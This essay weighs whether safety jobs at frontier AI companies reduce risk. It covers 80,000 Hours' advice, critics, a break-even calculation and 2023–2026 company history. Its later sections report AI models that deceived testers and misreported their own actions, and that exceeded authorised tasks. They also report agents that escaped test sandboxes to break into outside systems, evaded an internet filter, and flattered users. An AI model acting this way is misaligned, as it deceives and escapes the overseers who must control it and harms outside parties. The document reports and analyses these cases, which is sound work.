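Someone who contributes to a wrong may still do more good than harm. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours thinks this is true of many people in safety jobs at frontier AI companies. It makes the case in detail in its review of whether to take such a job, first published in June 2023, though its recommendation is "it's complicated". It thinks working at one of these companies is the most useful thing some of its readers could do, but that some jobs there might be extremely harmful.

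### What the advisers claim

80,000 Hours thinks a job can reduce risk even if the employer increases it. Security is the clearest case. Thieves who stole the weights of a powerful model could run it without the company's safeguards, so protecting the weights does good whether the company is careful or reckless. The advisers don't extend this argument to communications jobs, which help only if the company deserves to succeed. Alignment research falls somewhere in between. Better security adds little to the product, but a model that follows instructions is a better product, so an alignment researcher's effect depends partly on what the company does with the income.

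80,000 Hours says people inside the companies also have stronger models, more computing power, better infrastructure for experiments, more information and stronger colleagues. Someone designing a safety policy can talk to the people who will have to follow it. Even Joe Rogero, who advises software engineers never to work at a frontier AI company, credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark alignment research. But he objects that a company will use whatever it learns to advance capabilities if it can, and may contractually bar a researcher from taking her insights elsewhere. Working inside may therefore improve her research, but it gives the results first to people who want faster progress. The advantage of working inside has also shrunk, since 80,000 Hours now sees many more good options in government institutes, nonprofits and universities than before.

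80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on net, even when it also speeds up AI. This is the claim that matters most to an alignment researcher, and it has the least support. The example given is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which 80,000 Hours says has helped people control models and has arguably accelerated the field. It estimates neither effect, and admits that people disagree strongly about which alignment research has helped. An applicant can't tell from such a general guess whether her own project would reduce risk on net.

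By contrast, the advisers are fairly confident that most other jobs at these companies mainly accelerate AI. These include research on larger models and better architectures, but also sales, marketing, fundraising, HR and operations. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding these jobs unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to feel "awesome" about helping it. Its rule of thumb, which allows exceptions, is to avoid work that has acceleration as a primary effect. Because the rule is about the work's effects, it would also count against an alignment job that mostly helped to sell the model.

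The advisers have become less hopeful about changing a company from within. In 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab* listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance as an advantage. In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to rewrite the review because the previous year's events had made it more concerned about these jobs. The new version, published that August, says that influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, though it can be a bonus. The case therefore now depends less on the record of inside influence and more on what each employee's own work achieves.

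In September 2026, the review still listed August 2024 as its last substantial update and named the leading companies "as of summer 2024", so its discussion of work after pretraining is also out of date.

A newer page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, invites people already at frontier AI companies to reconsider their next step, because they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". The invitation covers engineers, policy staff and operations staff as well as researchers. In one of its three examples from OpenAI, current employees' complaints about the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments. The other two examples are Jade Leung, who left and became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left and founded the AI Futures Project. If those examples are typical, some of the value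 of a job at an AI company comes after the employee leaves.

### Being willing to leave

80,000 Hours advises anyone who takes a safety job at an AI company to be willing to leave if she concludes that the work is harmful. It recommends that she keep savings, friends whose incomes don't depend on the company's success, and sources of ideas outside the company. It also advises her to notice if her managers change her role so that it no longer has the effect she wanted. This can begin before she is hired. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other jobs to people who applied for roles aimed at catastrophic risk.

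Pay makes leaving harder. Companies often reward staff for staying, especially in the first few years, and some people stay longer than they think they should. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it or disclosing that the agreements existed.

Taking a safety job can also change what someone believes. One of the anonymous specialists 80,000 Hours consulted could easily imagine a person joining OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, making friends there, and becoming convinced that the risk is overblown without hearing any argument she would have accepted at the start. Another had noticed that people at such companies tend to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected wishful thinking and conformity. If they are right, a sincere promise to leave over harmful work offers little protection, because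 the job may stop her from judging the work harmful. She would do better to write down, before her first day, the events that would make her leave.

### What the specialists advised

In the survey those specialists took part in, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to jobs that advance capabilities. It chose people it thought would be well informed and knew to hold a range of views. Only 11 replied, and the question was broader than whether to take a safety job, so the answers are more useful as a collection of arguments than as a poll.

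By a rough sorting, three of the eleven specialists advise against such jobs in nearly all cases, two are wary but allow exceptions, and six are open to them on conditions. One opponent would accept capabilities research only if a team did it strictly in private and could refrain from deploying an unsafe system, but expects most teams that promise secrecy to keep publishing because they couldn't otherwise hire the best people. Another argues that the field is small and a few top people account for much of its progress, so a very talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both slows capabilities research and speeds up safety research.

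One of the wary specialists recommends discussing any alignment project that touches a bottleneck for AGI with other people before starting. The specialist expects most of these discussions to end in approval, because one project that isn't trying to advance capabilities adds little to the progress made by the many that are.

The six specialists who are more open to capabilities jobs have different reasons. One thinks the skills a junior employee gains outweigh the harm of her small contribution. 80,000 Hours is wary of this type of argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts, but doesn't reject it entirely. Another specialist would approve of a junior person taking a capabilities job to learn if she keeps friends who worry about AI risk and keeps reading about it, but would approve of taking one to lobby for safety only if the job were very senior.

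Another of the six thinks that the main thing people can affect is whether the leading AI companies trust each other enough to agree on rules. This specialist considers a capabilities job justified if the employee, without deceiving anyone, causes a 1% drop in one major lab's estimate of the chance that another will betray it. A 0.1% drop might be too little, and 10% would be more than enough. The specialist also thinks a researcher with a brilliant idea that would bring AGI six months closer should probably keep it from her employer. The threshold is clear, but an employee would have difficulty finding out whether she had changed such an estimate by 1% or not at all.

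The specialists who disagree about the jobs mostly disagree about how large the harms and benefits are. The one who favoured junior jobs says so too, and would probably give different advice if advancing capabilities by a month did much more harm than advancing alignment research by a month did good. None of the eleven specialists gives a numerical estimate of how the two compare.

### Someone else would do it

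A common reply is that companies have plenty of applicants, so if the researcher turns the job down, somebody else will do the same work and AI will arrive at the same time.

Suppose the best applicant for an alignment job would remove 10 units of risk in a year and add 4 by speeding up AI, while the runner-up would remove 7 and also add 4. By taking the job, the best applicant removes 3 more units than the runner-up would have and adds no more, even if every rival copies her technique. If the runner-up is a weaker engineer who would add only 2, the best applicant is responsible for 2 extra units of harm, against the same 3 of benefit. A full account would also include what the runner-up does after the rejection, since he might join a nonprofit or a less careful company.

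80,000 Hours gives little weight to replaceability, the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. When a company picks one applicant over another, it has some evidence that she will do the work better, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so one more good applicant probably means more work gets done. The advisers also think replaceability is usually too hard to model. Even if the harmful work will happen anyway, they see a strong common-sense moral case for not doing it oneself.

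The career advisers also say that companies find safety jobs very hard to fill. If so, there may be no one else to take the job, and the researcher has to count all of the risk she removes and all of the time she takes away.

Bernard Williams gave a famous example of the common-sense objection in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family, is offered a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research more eagerly. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out George's integrity, because it treats his deepest commitments as one more item to add up. A consequentialist can answer that the people the weapons would kill have more at stake than George does, and that his refusal would not help them.

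Another reply is that if every applicant excuses herself because someone else would take the job anyway, the laboratory fills up with people who wish it didn't exist. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, considers a similar argument about companies, that perhaps each should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow and stop racing. He answers that some competitors plan to keep racing whatever the others do, so a careful company that stops doesn't settle what they do. His answer is weaker for job applicants. People applying for the same alignment job probably have similar worries and reason in similar ways, so one applicant's decision is evidence of how the others will decide.

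Conor Barnes, who runs the advisers' job board, says it wouldn't list a job it thought harmful in the hope that a reader would do less harm there than another applicant. He says that is too fraught a thing to suggest to a stranger.

### The critics

Rogero thinks most safety work at AI companies helps them keep building larger models, or gives them an excuse to, while the hard problems of alignment remain unsolved. He sees this as the danger for a safety researcher, rather than being ordered to work on capabilities. He also rejects gaining experience as a reason to join, because anyone who can get hired to do machine learning research at a frontier company is already good enough to do it elsewhere. He doubts that staying inside to raise the alarm would work, since he expects companies to keep the most important information for senior staff and to move a whistleblower away from sensitive work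 after the first warning. He sums up the argument that someone else would take the job anyway as "better me than the alternative", and wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job. He recommends policy work and technical research outside the companies.

Remmelt Ellen criticised 80,000 Hours for listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, including IT support and product management. He first wrote to the organisation privately, then went public nine months later because little had changed. He argued that OpenAI's growth had drawn Google and others into a race, that many readers of the job board wouldn't know this history, and that the board was sending the companies highly skilled people. He also thought companies used alignment work as advertising, to avoid stricter rules and attract other idealistic staff.

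Somebody asked Ellen whether he would rather these companies had no safety staff at all. He said he would support employees who narrowed the purpose of their company's systems, as engineers do with other machines, and employees who exposed malpractice. But he would rather a company be openly reckless than fill safety posts that were close to ceremonial. The questioner replied that even someone in a ceremonial post can see what the company is doing, keep a record of warnings and be in place if the company's politics change. Ellen agreed that this might be enough if some of those people did blow the whistle, so this part of their disagreement is about whether they would.

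An academic who had written a report with OpenAI researchers came to think that their joint work had made OpenAI look more trustworthy than it was. The academic also thought that steering the most ethically motivated people into companies had weakened university research, a possible source of independent advice for governments. That loss doesn't appear in an employee's own record, because it consists of university work that was never done.

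### The job board dispute

The argument about listings returned in July 2024, when *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) accused OpenAI of manipulation and recklessness. Raemon cited, among other things, the agreements that silenced former staff and OpenAI's failure, as far as Raemon could tell, to deliver most of the computing power it had promised to a safety team. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there if they were skilled enough to keep their own judgement under pressure, but thought that a job board couldn't select for them.

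Barnes replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's priorities, but that a listing wasn't an endorsement. Since the news about OpenAI a month earlier, the job board had listed only security and direct safety jobs at the company. He thought it was good for the world to have talented people in those jobs, even if the safety staff lacked political power and OpenAI put capabilities first.

Raemon then asked how Barnes would recognise a job that was safety work in name only. Raemon's example was an OpenAI alignment posting that also invited applicants to push the frontiers of what language models can do. Raemon put the chance that it was really a capabilities job at 60%. Barnes relied on the team's description of its goals, which he didn't expect to be a straightforward lie. He would consider dropping a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year, or that rewrote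 its goals to be less about safety.

Those tests would identify jobs that are safety roles in name only, but they would miss safety work that also advances AI capabilities. The team that developed RLHF would have passed, since it published regularly and had safety among its stated aims, yet its method went into ChatGPT. To identify such work, the board would also need to ask who outside the safety team wants the results.

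Habryka had made a similar point about labels in March 2023, in reply to *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Eevee, 2023). Eevee asked effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, not to judge people in safety jobs by their employer. Eevee thought these people had probably already weighed the obvious objections. Habryka answered that a company can easily call a job "AI safety" and have the person build RLHF pipelines whose main result is billions of dollars of income. He did react differently to people in safety jobs, but thought worse of anyone who did capabilities work and called it safety.

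In the 2024 dispute he proposed that the board compare OpenAI to a tobacco company, where a person might work to reduce the harm the company does or to develop a less harmful product. The comparison suits the alignment researcher's problem well, because a chemist who invents a less harmful cigarette protects smokers but may also keep some people smoking who would otherwise have quit.

Barnes reworded the board's disclaimers within days. Critics still doubted that any wording could help much, because readers naturally see a listing on a job board for doing good as a recommendation. One critic asked whether anyone who learned about OpenAI only from the board would be good enough to make a difference there.

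### Why Carlsmith went

Carlsmith joined Anthropic after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. He concedes more than most people who defend such a move. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks no company should be allowed to impose such a risk. He also thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't let Anthropic try.

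He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, share the evidence and support regulation, and he expects Anthropic to do more of this than its rivals. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he admits that he is less sure than he would like to be, and that this comparison should include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing.

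Even if Anthropic does net harm, he says, that doesn't settle whether someone should work there. By default, an employee helps her employer do whatever it is already doing, so someone at a harmful company should expect to do harm. But her own work may do enough good to outweigh this. He believes this is true of several people he knows, including some at companies he thinks are worse than Anthropic. That doesn't settle whether their work is morally permissible, and on that question he relies on a strong intuition about those people rather than an argument.

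Carlsmith's own case depends on how useful his work will be in helping to write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He raises the objection that most of the danger from misaligned AI comes from systems that ignore such instructions, so better instructions wouldn't remove much of it. He partly agrees, but thinks that some danger comes from systems that follow badly written instructions, and that the document may affect other risks, such as misuse by people seeking power.

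One reader found the post incredible because it read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. The post doesn't contradict itself, since a person can think an industry shouldn't exist and still think that one job in it does good. But because the writer concedes so much about the company, his case for working there depends almost entirely on his estimate of what he personally will add.

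Carlsmith takes several of the precautions that the advisers recommend. He agreed with Anthropic in advance that he could publish freely on anything except his work there, and he intends to manage his finances so that he could leave. He also published his reasons for joining, partly so that nobody would mistake the move for full approval. But he accepted equity, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why, arguing that someone evaluating Claude's instructions should not stand to lose huge sums if the evaluation suggests that it is unsafe to continue. Carlsmith had already acknowledged some remaining risk of distorted incentives.

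The advisers and their best-known recent example are connected to each other and to the industry. 80,000 Hours' largest funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses this in a note. These connections don't make the arguments wrong, but an applicant who wants independent advice should also ask someone outside that circle.

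### A break-even sum

The case for taking the job comes down to a comparison. The work reduces the risk of catastrophe if

R > w × k,

where R is how far the work lowers the probability of catastrophe, w is the number of weeks by which it brings powerful AI closer, and k is how far each lost week raises that probability. R and k are in percentage points, and R and w are measured against what would have happened if she had turned the job down.

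One specialist surveyed by 80,000 Hours offers a starting point for estimating how much one person's work speeds up AI. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds 1/6,000 to the effort. If progress speeds up in proportion, a year of average work brings powerful AI closer by 8,760 hours divided by 6,000, or about an hour and a half. But if a few top people account for much of the progress, as another specialist believes, the average is misleading. A year's work by someone a hundred times as productive would bring powerful AI about six days closer.

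The values of R and k below are invented. A k of 0.04 means that losing a year of preparation adds about two percentage points to the risk.

| Illustrative case | R | w | k | w × k | Net reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average researcher | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.0096 |
| Top researcher | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.035 | −0.025 |
| Top researcher, lost weeks matter less | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
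| Top researcher, more effective safety work | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.015 |

The third researcher does the same work as the second but does good instead of harm, because losing a week matters less. The fourth does good because someone that talented may also be better at safety research. A top researcher has to lower the risk by 0.035 percentage points to break even at the higher value of k. If the total risk were 10%, that would mean removing about one part in 290 of it in a year, which is a lot for one person.

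Nobody has measured R. Researchers can show that a technique makes a model deceive users less often, but they have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much that lowers the chance of one. Nobody has measured k either, and people who worry about a hardware overhang think it could be negative, which would make acceleration a benefit. People have only guessed at w, and the guesses for ChatGPT, the most studied case, range from one week to sixteen. Companies could measure one part of the calculation by tracking what happened to applicants they rejected, but they have little reason to publish the results.

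An applicant can still test her case by changing the numbers. If it fails when k doubles, she needs a good reason for her value of k, and describing her research more impressively won't help. If it still holds when w and k are both ten times larger, she doesn't need to worry about the exact figures.

Job titles play no part in the sum. If it favours an alignment researcher, it equally favours a product engineer whose work has the same effects. 80,000 Hours sorts jobs by type because it is advising strangers, and the type is the best evidence it has about a job's effects. Its exceptions fit this reading. It thinks an operations job that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company may do good, while Barnes leaves some of OpenAI's "safety-ish" jobs off its job board because he doubts their focus.

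Even if a safety job lowers risk on balance, that doesn't justify everything an employee does in it. Suppose her work over a year lowered the risk by 0.02 points overall, but one project that year raised it by 0.03. If she could have declined that project and kept the rest, she would have lowered the risk by 0.05, so the good she did elsewhere doesn't justify that project.

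## Whether safety staff have made AI companies safer

Nobody has measured how much one safety job lowers the risk of catastrophe, but the companies' recent history gives rough evidence. Since 2023, safety staff have drafted policies, tested models, signed letters and resigned, and the companies have sometimes changed course afterwards. But companies also change course because of lawsuits, scandals and sales forecasts, so an episode is evidence of the staff's influence only to the extent that their work explains the decision better than those other causes do.

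### Frameworks that other companies copied

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for models that could do more harm. If tests suggested that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter security and stronger protection against misuse before going further. Anthropic also promised to pause training if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. Its staff drew on work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies.

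The later documents use much the same tests, thresholds and required safeguards, so the staff who wrote Anthropic's policy probably influenced them. But the British government had also asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit, so most would have had to write something anyway. The staff contributed a detailed example early enough for competitors to copy and legislators to build on. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework.

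In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its policy. Semafor reported that the new version dropped the pledge to pause, and that Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing hurts a company most when a rival is close behind, which is also when the company is most tempted to skip safeguards, so Anthropic gave up the promise where it mattered most. Safety staff were not necessarily overruled, since some may have agreed that a company achieves little by stopping alone, as Carlsmith had argued a few months earlier. But anyone who had joined because of the pledge lost a reason to work there.

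David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches. He resigned in the autumn of 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, quotes the essay in which Robinson explained why. Robinson thinks that new rules won't be enough unless the companies' culture changes too. As far as he knows, he never had a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. According to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026), he also said that OpenAI kept training and releasing the dangerous models it was warning about. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and it had recently done both.

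### A cancelled release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that people had authorised without checking with them first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less likely than earlier models to give up on hard tasks, so OpenAI held back a product that was better in one respect.

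Researchers ran the tests and flagged the results, and OpenAI then cancelled the launch. Press accounts attribute the decision to the company as a whole, so it isn't clear whether Jain could have blocked the release herself or had to persuade Altman.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents due that week. Florida's attorney general had also asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Releasing a model that OpenAI knew exceeded its instructions would have helped the company's opponents at the hearing and in court. The product team might have objected too, because customers don't want an agent that lies about its work.

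But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release the model. Its developer conference was about to open, and Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the cancellation became public. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, although some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. By September 2026 managers were either giving testers' findings more weight or more afraid of a scandal, and possibly both. The lawsuit could make managers cautious, but to know which model to hold back, they needed someone to have measured how often this one misreported its actions.

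The effect on the pace of development was small. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, and it has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that the newer model matches Anthropic's best on one capabilities index. The safety staff probably spared users a less trustworthy model, but OpenAI didn't fall far behind.

### Pauses after the break-ins

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests.

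OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). OpenAI also suspended one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training again, this time for its most capable models, after an agent in training got round a filter on internet access and questioned a public chatbot.

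The halts came when they did because of the incidents. Safety staff at both companies had warned for years that people might lose control of AI systems, but no comparable halt in training had become public. Then both companies halted some training within weeks of a break-in. Anthropic had dropped its formal pledge to pause only months earlier, so the pledge didn't cause its halt.

Staff had more influence on how the companies responded. A company can respond to an escape by simply fixing the flaw that allowed it. OpenAI also brought in METR to investigate, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation was one of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Outside investigators need someone inside who knows how the system works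 and is willing to explain it, so his work probably made the findings more complete. It is less clear whether staff also lengthened the pause.

The pauses were also short compared with the acceleration that critics complain about. Christiano and Habryka's guesses of how much ChatGPT sped up AI as a whole ranged from one week to sixteen. A company that suspends part of its training for two weeks delays the arrival of powerful AI by less than two weeks, because its other teams and its competitors keep working. The added monitoring was probably the larger benefit. OpenAI's upgraded software is meant to flag unusual behaviour by an agent within 15 minutes.

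### Pacing the Frontier

In the same month as the Hugging Face attack, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to slow the development of AI. It had 1,386 signatures, according to Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed it. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes her guess that this was 8 to 10% of everyone working at frontier companies. Hundreds of the signatories worked at OpenAI. A group that large probably included many people outside safety roles, so the letter is better evidence of what employees in general can do than of what safety staff can do.

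The government hadn't imposed any such limit by early October, but the companies' leaders had started to use similar language. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow down together. Altman agreed and said pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Both men promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Altman's remark is some evidence that employees had put the subject on the agenda. But the letter was two months old by then, and the break-ins had happened in the meantime. Four days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that more than 100 million people saw. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, credit Coxon's post with starting the surge of public attention and say that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it. The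 executives also had a self-interested reason to call for one, since a company that fears losing ground gains from a slowdown that binds its rivals.

A company's requests to lawmakers are a stricter test of its safety than an essay is. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin says that Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law under which only the Commerce Secretary could seek a halt to training. The secretary would have to convince a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and the order would expire after 45 days. States could no longer require companies to publish safety plans. Such a law would make it difficult to enforce the pacing that the signatories wanted.

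Wiblin grants that Anthropic had reason to distrust the Trump administration with broader powers, but he objects that because the company lobbied in private, its staff could hardly argue against the draft. Heavy criticism online led Anthropic to say it would rewrite the part that restricts the states. It isn't known whether employees added to the pressure, but they could have done so only after the draft leaked.

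### Twenty percent of the computers

The best-known promise to a safety team is also the clearest failure. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and by Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over the four years.

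Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as the total grew. If the total grew tenfold by 2027, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2% of it. OpenAI also hadn't said how much the team would get each year, so it could say that the rest was still to come. Within a year, press reports citing people who knew the team's work said that it had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

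Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders had left earlier that year, and OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). After Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

Part of this may have had little to do with safety. Sutskever, a leader of the team, had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which could have hurt the team's budget. The collapse is therefore weaker evidence about safety teams in general, though it shows how much this one depended on Sutskever's standing. Before it collapsed, the team introduced the weak-to-strong supervision problem, which Anthropic's automated researchers later worked on.

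OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which the company closed in February 2026, is a much weaker example. It had only six or seven members, and its job was to explain the company's mission to employees and the public, not to make models safer. Critics who list it alongside Superalignment are relying partly on the word "alignment" in its name. OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist", though he has since left the company.

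The Preparedness team is a more serious case, because it assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, from measuring dangerous capabilities to developing new capabilities in AI reasoning. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denied. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) compares the two accounts. In both, separate senior staff are now responsible for subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI adds that they all report to Jain.

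Constantin worries that no single team now looks at all of a model's risks together. That is reasonable, because a model might be tolerable on each risk taken separately and still be too dangerous overall. But Jain can look at them together, and about six weeks after the report she explained why OpenAI had cancelled a release. The reorganisation evidently didn't stop the company from acting on safety tests, though it may have left Jain with more to judge by herself.

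### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and a third safety researcher, Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak says managers told him, without putting anything in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that "talking to METR was my job". Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and that, according to the three, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had recently voiced alarm in public about the speed of AI development, Korbak about OpenAI's conduct, and Balesni about the chance that AI kills everyone.

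The dismissed staff believe OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its interests. OpenAI says the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns, and refers to a further breach of trust that it won't describe. Wiblin thinks the company's first reasons sounded like pretexts, partly because they differed for each person although all three meetings took place at the same time. He also mentions later reporting that the dismissals resulted from a leak investigation. That would be consistent with either account, since a company can investigate a real leak and still be more willing to dismiss the people who annoy it.

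In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the researchers asked the company to keep its promise about embedded evaluators. They also asked it to preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning, which is one of the best ways to catch a model misbehaving, and to say clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, though, as Zvi observes, it would have said so whether or not it meant it. Outside evaluators have since started work at the company, but Zvi calls them only "somewhat embedded". Altman had made the promise a month before the letter, so little of this can be credited to the letter.

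The dismissals could do damage even if OpenAI's reasons were good. Suppose an outside evaluator asks a safety researcher for a log that would help explain an incident. Before October she might have removed the customer names and sent it. Now she knows that a colleague lost his job over such conversations, but not what he did wrong, so she will probably ask a lawyer first or send less. OpenAI could undo much of the damage by publishing the rule that the three broke.

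### Leaving and staying

When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic to continue his alignment research. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August of that year. Those who moved to a competitor weakened safety work at OpenAI but strengthened it at their new company, so the industry may have lost less than OpenAI did.

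Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a departure note that he had repeatedly seen people struggle to act on their values. The remark is troubling from someone in his position, but it doesn't refer to a particular decision, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic overruled him on something important.

Journalists often also mention Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI at about the same time. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* describes her job as working on ethical and policy questions, including how people get access to AI systems and who pays for them. This was at most marginally a safety role, and she left because OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She thought users had told the chatbot private things about their health and relationships that advertisers might eventually exploit. Her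 objection to the business is serious, but it is not evidence that OpenAI ignored its safety researchers on catastrophic risk.

Coxon was a pretraining researcher with no safety role, who had spent three years making models more capable, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and said he was leaving the industry. According to the summary of his argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he didn't claim it was fake. He thought colleagues who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision by themselves.

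He told Axios, according to Mint, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected it to as the race got tighter, because people under pressure cut corners. His resignation is weak evidence that safety staff at Anthropic had already failed, because it rests mainly on a prediction. He knew the work on larger models well but may have seen less of the safety teams.

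Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company wasn't clearly on track to have one. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) argues that public agreement from staff still at the company set the episode apart from earlier resignations.

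Hubinger judges that Anthropic is doing its best, but that is only part of a reason to work there. Stanciuc infers the rest of the reason, which is that nobody at these companies thinks they can stop alone, because stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least. Hubinger may well agree, but he didn't say so in his reply.

Coxon and Hubinger could agree about everything in that exchange and still both be right, Coxon to leave and Hubinger to stay. A company that loses Coxon has one fewer person making its models more powerful, while losing an alignment lead leaves it with fewer people looking for the missing plan. The lack of a plan is a reason for Hubinger to leave if it means that his team's work is unlikely to succeed, but a reason to stay if the work might succeed with more time and better people. Which is true depends on the research, not on his job title. His position did affect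 the public argument, because a departing 27-year-old was harder to dismiss as an alarmist once the head of alignment science had agreed with him.

Robinson stayed at OpenAI for three and a half years before he decided that the company's approach no longer worked. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he says that releasing products to the public and learning from the results had worked well for chatbots, but that agents which act in the world need far more caution. He wants the kind of redundancy a commercial airport has, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash. Achiam, who had worked with him, said the core of this criticism was correct. Robinson's case suggests that a person can do useful safety work for years and then reasonably conclude that the job has changed.

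### Prevented harms and public failures
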